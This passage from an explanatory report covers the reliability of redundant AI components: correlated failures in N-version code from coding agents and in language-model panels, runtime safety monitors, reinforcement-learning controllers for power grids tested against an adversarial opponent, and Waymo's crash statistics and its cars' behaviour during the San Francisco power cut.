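| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.00% |
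| 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 1.12% |

In the last case, voting does harm, because most programs are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the few that are right.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty is distributed across inputs, so they assumed a distribution they found plausible. In this distribution, about 99% of the inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest ones cause a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program then fails with a probability of about 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but this distribution requires 17. In another of their examples, adding versions beyond seven makes the system less reliable.

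Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the two failed independently. For instance, a thermal camera works well in the dark, where an ordinary camera does not. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for a model of redundant hardware.

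This is a good argument for forcing the versions to differ instead of just keeping the teams apart. But it shows only what is possible, and the designer still has to find methods with different weaknesses. For two-out-of-three systems, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

### The same experiment with coding agents

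Writing 27 programs used to be expensive, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 23 language models, which wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

These programs didn't fail independently either. Two or more failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the triangle they form is long and flat, a much smaller circle can contain it.

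Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, averaged over all 17,296 possible trios. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average was about 173. No trio failed more than 419 times, but the trios that failed at all averaged 416 failures. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs shared.

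*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, most of them small, on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs raised reliability, the chance that a program passes every test for its problem, from 0.88 to 0.90. That was 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given.

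They also compared different sources of diversity:

| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Same prompting strategy | 41% |
| Mixed models, languages or prompts | 44% in each comparison |

Using different models therefore matters most, and changing the prompt has little effect. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. This is a problem for critical systems, where handling rare and awkward inputs is a main reason for having a backup.

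### Redundant object detectors

N-version machine learning applies the same idea to trained networks. The versions can differ in their architecture, their training data or the input they receive. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared two of these options in a driving simulator. In one setup, the same network processed images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. In the other, up to five networks with different architectures processed images from a single camera.

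They measured how many errors all versions had in common, using a finer form of a measure that Machida had introduced for image classifiers. No voting rule can correct such an error, because no version has the right answer. They also combined the detections by keeping those that at least half of the versions made, and scored the result from 0 to 1:

| Setup | Errors common to all versions | Score after voting |
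|---|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 19.4% | 0.522 |
| Same network, three cameras | 13.3% | 0.402 |
| Same network, five cameras | 9.7% | 0.374 |
| Three architectures, one camera | 6.8% | 0.560 |
| Four architectures, one camera | 5.0% | 0.609 |
| Five architectures, one camera | 4.4% | 0.559 |

Adding a second architecture reduced shared errors to 9.6%, about as much as adding four cameras. The architectures have to differ substantially. Two networks from the YOLO family of detectors shared 15.6% of errors, compared with 7.1% for FCOS and SSD, which are built differently.

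But fewer shared errors did not reliably lead to better results. With extra cameras, the score after voting fell because the side cameras had a worse view of the objects that counted. With different architectures, the score rose, but the best single network, RetinaNet, scored 0.588, higher than the vote of either three or five networks. A majority vote discards a correct detection if only one network detects a pedestrian.

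All five cameras were the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show how much adding a radar would help. Radar works on a different physical principle and doesn't need daylight, so its errors might overlap less with a camera's. Nagao and Machida also didn't test networks that differ only in their training data.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, which is only useful if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions,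 they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the first collection, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which a designer needs to know.

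In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A system that picks one of the models' answers can therefore get at most 94.8% of these problems right, whatever voting rule it uses. With only 17 such problems, the true share that every model gets wrong could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

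The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%. Chen proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail. Three models and four questions are enough to show why:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: wrong models | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Second case: wrong models | A, B and C | A | B | C |

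In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair has one miss in common, so the pairwise correlations are identical. In the first case, the three models never all miss the same question, but the majority is wrong on three questions. In the second, all three miss one question, and that is the only one the majority gets wrong. So an engineer who knows only how often pairs of models fail together can't work out how well a vote among three will do.

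Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined panels of language models that grade text. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, 0.39, into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These figures may be worse than they would be for clear-cut questions, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which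 people disagree.

Choosing models from different families may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on whether statements were true or false. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both accept a false statement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

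Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but their rate of shared errors was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, pairs from different families had a lower correlation but a slightly higher rate of shared errors. They concluded that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

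That seems right for models that are often wrong, but not for very reliable components. If both models err 20% of the time, chance overlap adds 4 percentage points to their shared error rate and a correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8. If both err 0.01% of the time, practically all the shared errors come from the correlation, which is then roughly the share of one model's mistakes that the other repeats, like c in the voting formula. At a correlation of 0.26, a second model would catch only about three-quarters of the first one's mistakes. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on hard test questions hold for such rare errors, and measuring this directly would take an enormous number of tests.

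### A simple backup

A backup can be much less capable than the main component if it only has to keep the system safe. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simple, well-verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The machine stays safe whatever the advanced controller does, as long as the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work.

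The switch has to be timed carefully. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, plus another 10 if the monitor and the brakes take half a second to react, so the monitor has to switch at least 50 metres before an obstacle. A monitor that switches at 100 metres leaves a bigger margin, but it will often stop the car when the advanced controller would have steered around the obstacle.

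Two versions of a program can also serve as a monitor, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, since the crew could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

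These designs rely on having something safe to do next. A train can stop at a red signal, and a car can pull over, although it may then need remote help. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup that can keep flying. The hybrid version of ACAS Xu falls back on its original table. A pedestrian detector has no comparable fallback, and its monitor also needs some way to detect that the network has missed someone.

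### What one monitor caught

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes FAME, a method for building such monitors. Engineers write a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how quantities may change over time. Software then turns the rule into a small program that checks the network's outputs while the system runs.

They tested the monitor on a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The rule was that anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it remains there. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time.

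In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures (93.5%). In one of the failures it caught, low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking nearby had vanished. In the two failures it missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

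With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. A bigger problem is that Yang and Wang counted failures using the same rule that the monitor checks. The 93.5% is therefore mainly evidence that the monitor implements its rule correctly, and only weak evidence of what share of all dangerous mistakes it would catch. The rule applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so a person the network never detects doesn't trigger it. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the method is only as good as its rules, and propose adding a new rule after each kind of miss.

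Even a true detection rate of 93.5% would reduce undetected failures only by a factor of about 15. If the network failed dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the monitor would miss one failure about every 15,000 hours. To reach the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the monitor would have to catch 99.999% of failures. The car would also have to react in time to each detected failure, which the experiment didn't measure.

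False alarms can be dangerous too, since a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may cause a crash. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. Suppose it is 1%, and the network fails dangerously in 10 of 10,000 scenarios. The monitor would then catch about nine failures and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten emergency stops would be unnecessary. Loosening the rule would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more failures.

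Yang and Wang suggest that a carmaker could meet the strictest level of ISO 26262 by pairing a network that is hard to verify with such a monitor, which is easier to verify. This argument holds only if the two don't fail from the same cause. FAME's monitor depends on the network's own labels, which is why it missed the pedestrian labelled as a statue. A monitor with its own radar would be more independent, but it would also need a way to tell a pedestrian from a signpost.

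## Power grids: testing AI controllers against lost lines

An electricity grid has redundant parts that share the load, so when one line fails, the others have to carry its power too. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N parts to keep working normally after losing any one of them, such as a line or a power station. Researchers use this simple fault model to test AI controllers by disconnecting a line in a simulated grid and checking whether the controller prevents a blackout.

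### How one lost line becomes a blackout

Suppose three identical lines supply a city that uses 150 megawatts (MW), and each line can safely carry 70 MW. Normally each carries 50 MW. Then a tree falls on one of them:

1. The other two lines now carry 75 MW each, which is 5 MW too much.
2. If nobody acts, protective equipment disconnects one of the overloaded lines before the heat damages it.
3. The last line would have to carry 150 MW, more than twice its limit. It disconnects too, and the city goes dark.

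This is a cascade. The grid was already breaking the N-1 rule beforehand, even though every line was at only 71% of its limit. To comply, the city can import at most 140 MW, which two lines can carry, and must get the other 10 MW from a local power station. This keeps a third of the lines' total capacity in reserve. If a line then fails, the city keeps its power, but the grid can't survive another loss until the operators cut the import to 70 MW.

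Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to produce more or less, which is called redispatch. Changing how lines connect at a substation is cheaper. Power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, not their spare capacity, so one line can be overloaded while its neighbour is at half capacity, and switching can shift the flow. But there are many options. A substation with ten connections, each of which can go to either of two metal bars, has 512 distinct arrangements, and two such substations together have 262,144.

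Operators traditionally simulate every possible loss for the hours ahead. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, write that operators are moving from updates every three hours to updates every 15 minutes, which leaves too little time to simulate every loss. The three, who work for the French grid operator RTE, propose training a controller in advance instead.

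### A competition with an opponent

RTE and its partners run the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Participants submit an agent, a program that observes the grid and chooses actions. Most use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in simulation and training makes rewarded actions more likely. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, whose robustness track added an opponent that disconnects lines.

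The grid was about a third of a standard synthetic network with 118 nodes. Each scenario lasted one simulated week, in steps of five minutes, and ended early if any customer lost power. The opponent followed a narrow fault model:

- It disconnected one line a day, at a random time, for four hours.
- It could attack only ten lines, which the agents already had to do without during planned maintenance.
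- It tended to pick lines that were carrying more than their usual load.

An agent scored 0 if it did no better than doing nothing, and 80 if it kept the grid running all week. Agents could earn up to 20 more points for lower operating costs, but none earned any. The final score was the average over 24 test weeks, two from each month.

Baidu's team won with 59.3 points, ahead of Huawei with 46.9 and State Grid of China with 44.6. The organisers' expert system, which follows hand-written rules, scored about 25. Baidu first used simple expert systems to cut the possible actions from more than 70,000 to 1,000. It then trained a neural network to choose among them, partly with an evolutionary method that varies the weights at random and keeps the best versions. This added about ten points in the last days of the competition.

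All of the top ten agents tried out candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one, and the teams added rules such as doing nothing while no line is near its limit. The fifth-placed team used no machine learning, but simulated a limited list of sensible actions and scored 41.4, only about five points less than Huawei.

In nine of the 24 weeks, mostly in winter, when demand is high, every agent failed before the end. Marot and colleagues thought that switching alone could have kept the grid running in four of these weeks, that three also needed redispatch, and that two were nearly impossible with the actions allowed. In one December week, the opponent cut a major line at 6 a.m. Baidu's agent prevented a blackout by taking 20 actions in four hours, some of them in combinations that the organisers call super-human. It failed after a later attack that, according to the organisers, "a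 human could most probably have solved".

That week is also one of the two they describe as nearly impossible, and the judgements are hard to reconcile. No human operators appeared on the leaderboard, so "super-human" refers to how complicated the moves were, not to a measured victory over people.

The organisers picked the weeks to cover a range of problems, so nine failures in 24 is not an estimate of the blackout rate. Even 24 weeks without a blackout would be compatible with a failure rate of about 12% per week, by the rule of three.

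### Surviving an attack and being prepared for one

Omnes and colleagues ran several agents with and without the opponent:

| Agent | Trained for a competition with the opponent? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (2020 winner) | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| State Grid of China | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| A top agent from an earlier competition | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |
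| Baseline that only reconnects lines | – | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The earlier agent lost two-thirds of its score when lines began to fail. This suggests that training against an opponent helps, but the result compares different teams' agents, and only one strong agent had trained without the opponent. Omnes and colleagues say they can't draw a firm conclusion from it.

In a test closer to the N-1 rule, they switched off the opponent, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step, and checked for overloads before the agent could respond. Baidu's agent was the best prepared in almost every week. Huawei's and State Grid's agents were little better than the baseline that only reconnects lines, although they had scored far more points in the competition. Omnes and colleagues think these agents mostly repair the damage after a line is lost.

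An agent can therefore do well in the competition while running the grid in a state that the N-1 rule forbids. In the three-line example, it would import 150 MW and count on cutting the import in the minutes after a line fails. That uses the lines more fully, but the city's supply then depends on the agent working correctly in those minutes.

### Agents since 2020

The organisers concluded that such an agent is better suited to assisting an operator than to running the grid alone. The 2021 competition kept the opponent and the limit of ten lines. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that a very aggressive opponent would make the competition an unrealistic game. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe an agent that alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence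 in its actions.

Recent agents still rely on engineering knowledge. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a board-game method that searches possible future moves. They found that reinforcement learning alone was not enough, and that their agent worked reliably only with a few hand-written rules, a simple binary reward and observations restricted to how heavily each line was loaded. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a neural network to predict which actions risk an overload, so the agent considers only a few. The method balances speed and quality well, but specialised methods still perform better on the 118-node grid.

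Another approach adds a runtime monitor. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the monitor simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98% of its limit, the monitor blocks it and the agent does nothing instead. This prevents the agent from causing an overload that the simulator can predict. But doing nothing can also be unsafe, as in the three-line example, where it leads to the blackout after the tree falls. One step of lookahead also can't detect an action that looks harmless now but leaves the agent with no safe action an hour later.

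### In real control rooms

Grid operators have been more cautious. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a system that the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses in its control room. Each evening, the tool shows operators several ways to reconfigure nine substations in a congested part of the grid the next day. It also shows how each option would affect line loads, including after the loss of any single element. The operators choose which option to use. Simple changes often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

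Leyli-abadi and colleagues call TenneT's tool the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room, but its first version is very different from the competition agents. It searches for good plans with conventional optimisation, and machine learning is only a proposed way to speed up the search. TenneT found that new plans every day would overload the operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. The deployed version therefore offers a shortlist that engineers update about once a month.

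*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use the tool. They all completed the set tasks, some with help, and their trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. But the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, so the results don't show whether operators would notice it.

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has gone further with a different task, keeping generation and consumption matched at all times. It pays for extra energy to correct any difference. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an AI tool introduced between January and May 2025 decides how much energy to activate, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators regularly check the results. Steiner writes for Swissgrid's own website and reports no error rate.

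A review for NESO, the British system operator, found no tool for reconfiguring the grid that automatically handles line loads, voltage and stability accurately and at scale. According to the review, existing tools are confined to test environments or limited control-room support. Language-model agents are at an even earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets these agents run grid simulations for engineers, and lists reliability among the open problems.

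### Proving the worst case

Formal verification can cover every level of demand within a stated range. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, first applied it to networks that classify whether a grid is safe under the N-1 rule. On a nine-node grid, one network classified 97.8% of test cases correctly. The verifier proved that this network answers "safe" whenever every input is within the lowest 32.7% of its range. The grid itself is safe only up to 31.7%, so the network must misclassify some unsafe states between the two limits as safe.

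Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, turned to networks that predict the cheapest safe output for each power station. Operators solve this problem many times a day, and a network can answer much faster than a conventional solver. But it can also ask a power station for more than it can produce, or overload a line. Venzke and colleagues let demand at each location vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and calculated the largest possible violation. These are their results for power station limits, averaged over five networks per grid:

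| Nodes in grid | Average violation in tests | Largest in 100,000 samples | Proven worst case | Worst case as share of maximum demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 0.9% |
| 39 | 0.7 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW | 4.3% |
| 118 | 8 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW | 23.5% |
| 300 | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 15.6% |

On the 118-node grid, the worst-case violation is about 120 times the average and nearly seven times the largest in the samples. For line limits on the same grid, the worst case is 33 times the largest sampled violation. On a 57-node grid, however, the networks were proven never to overload a line.

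The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, so a network trained on demand between 60% and 100% has a much better worst case if operators use it only between 68% and 92%. On three grids, this restriction cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value.

However, the proofs assume that the grid's layout never changes, so they no longer apply if a line fails, which is the situation the N-1 rule covers. Engineers could train and verify a separate network for each possible loss. The calculation took about five minutes per network on a laptop, averaged over all the grids. At that pace, the 186 single-line losses on the 118-node grid would take about 15 hours, and the 17,205 possible pairs of lost lines about two months. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) instead applies verification to networks that model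 line switching.

Venzke and colleagues also used simplified equations that ignore changes in voltage. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use the full equations on grids with 57 to 793 nodes. During training, they calculate bounds on the worst violation and penalise the neural network for them, which substantially reduced the worst cases. They also report the first verification of all operating limits for large networks of this kind, meaning a proven bound on each violation, which isn't always zero. One of their two designs predicts the voltage at every node. Its predictions may not quite match the actual demand, and they accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system.

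*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that judging a neural network by its worst case takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic. That is fair when a computer can check each answer before anyone uses it. Calculating the flows that a proposed plan would cause is much easier than finding the best plan, so the control room can reject a bad plan and run the conventional solver instead. A rare large error then causes a delay without compromising safety, provided the solver finishes soon enough and the data are right.

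### What the simulations leave out

The competition's opponent only disconnects lines, one at a time. Planning rules for real grids cover many other failures. CAISO's *Contingency Category Comparison*, a summary of the North American rules by California's grid operator, includes the loss of a power station followed by another loss, circuit breakers that stick, protective relays that fail to operate, and two overlapping losses. It also includes the loss of several lines on the same tower, which is a common-cause failure. An agent's score against the opponent doesn't show how it would handle any of these.

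The simulator also calculates a steady state every five minutes. It doesn't model the seconds after a fault, when unstable voltage or frequency can disconnect equipment before any agent can act. The first version of GridOptions also left stability checks for later.

Competition agents also see the complete state of the grid, and they can test an action in the same simulator that then determines the result. Real operators have neither advantage. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that missing or erroneous data are common in real networks. If a faulty sensor reports 50 MW on a line that carries 75 MW, the agent, its simulator and a safety module that uses the same data can all be wrong in the same way. AI4REALNET, a European research project with RTE and TenneT among its partners, has begun to simulate failures and cyberattacks in its tests. According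 to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's evaluation plan has 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures, and covers operators' trust and workload.

### What the security agencies ask for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the switches in a substation. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI and train their staff, check whether they need AI for the task, set up governance and continuous monitoring, keep people in the loop, and have safeguards in case the AI fails.

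CISA's list of risks includes models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Drift is a realistic concern for grids. Where TenneT uses its tool, new solar parks have changed the direction and size of the flows, so a model trained on older data would face conditions that are rare in that data. Regularly comparing the model's predictions with measured flows can catch this.

It is harder to test whether operators can still catch the AI's mistakes. An operator who has followed good advice for a year may stop checking it and lose practice at solving the problem without help. GridOptions is designed to prevent this by showing the evidence for and against several plans instead of recommending one. A direct test would be to include some bad plans in a training session and count how many the operators reject. With only eight users, even if each rejected one bad plan, the true rate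 at which operators accept such plans could still be about 30%.

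## Robotaxis: road evidence and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Most of the grid controllers have run only in simulators, but robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so researchers can compare their crash record with that of human drivers. The record is good, but crash statistics don't measure failures like the one in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left many robotaxis stopped in the streets.

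### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance:

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of US drivers. If there is one death, the fleet has to drive about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injury rates are much easier to measure because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. RAND put the 2015 rates at 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles.

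Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo got its miles by carrying passengers instead. It had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. At 16 million miles a month, the fleet probably passed 275 million in July, years after it began carrying the public.

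That milestone would prove something about deaths only if no crash involving a Waymo had killed anyone. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

The figure of 275 million is also only a rough guide. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars, but a robotaxi company has to count it against the miles of its own car alone. This makes the benchmark too strict. But the national rate also includes fast rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than city streets, and this makes the benchmark too lenient.

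### What the crash record supports

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
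| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and leaves out crashes whose reports it has not yet obtained. If five of those crashes turned out to be serious, the estimated reduction would fall to 86%.

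The improvement is smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared to 169 for human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that stops unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. For head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, the difference between 9 and 13 is too small to be statistically significant.

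The data therefore strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets. They don't establish a death rate, and they don't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, or snow, which is rare in the cities it serves.

### Building the human baseline

Nobody records every human crash, so Waymo has to estimate the human rate:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
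2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments.

Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The reduction also depends on which city's human rate is used for comparison. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

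The baseline includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars, so the comparison shows whether replacing the average driver with a Waymo reduces crashes, but not whether a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody has good data on the miles that drunk people drive, but it cites an insurance study, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with newer human-driven ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The baseline also does not account for the time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

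Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Both points limit how far the results generalise, but neither explains the fall in injuries. The human baseline would have to be more than five times too high to account for that fall. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data for others to check. The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has praised this openness.

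### What a software update does to earlier miles

The 271 million miles cover every software release since the service began. Each release is technically a different program, and a new one can be worse than the last. Waymo replies that separate figures for each release would have little statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that studies of automatic braking also combine several manufacturers' systems.

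If a release drove 16 million miles in a month, it would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, compared with about 60 for human drivers over the same distance. A month is therefore enough to notice if the release is as bad as a human driver. Human drivers would have only about three serious crashes over that distance, so even if the release had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. The same release would have to run unchanged for about 17 months to show anything about deaths.

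The earlier miles still provide some evidence about the process that produces the releases, but a good record gives only limited assurance about the next release. Waymo uses the record to check its methods for approving releases.

Robotaxi incidents in construction zones show how hard it can be to confirm that a repair has worked. In June 2026, a recall covered almost 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways because such incursions kept happening despite corrective action. Three Waymos had entered the same closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped freeway rides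 in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The cars on Highway 101 didn't hit anyone, so they added nothing to the crash statistics. But three cars running the same software made the same mistake in the same place, as would be expected from a systematic fault.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service. The city's version is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

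| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | The cars' requests for remote help rise well above the usual number |
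| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the intersection for an answer. Answers normally came quickly. When many cars sent requests at once, the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

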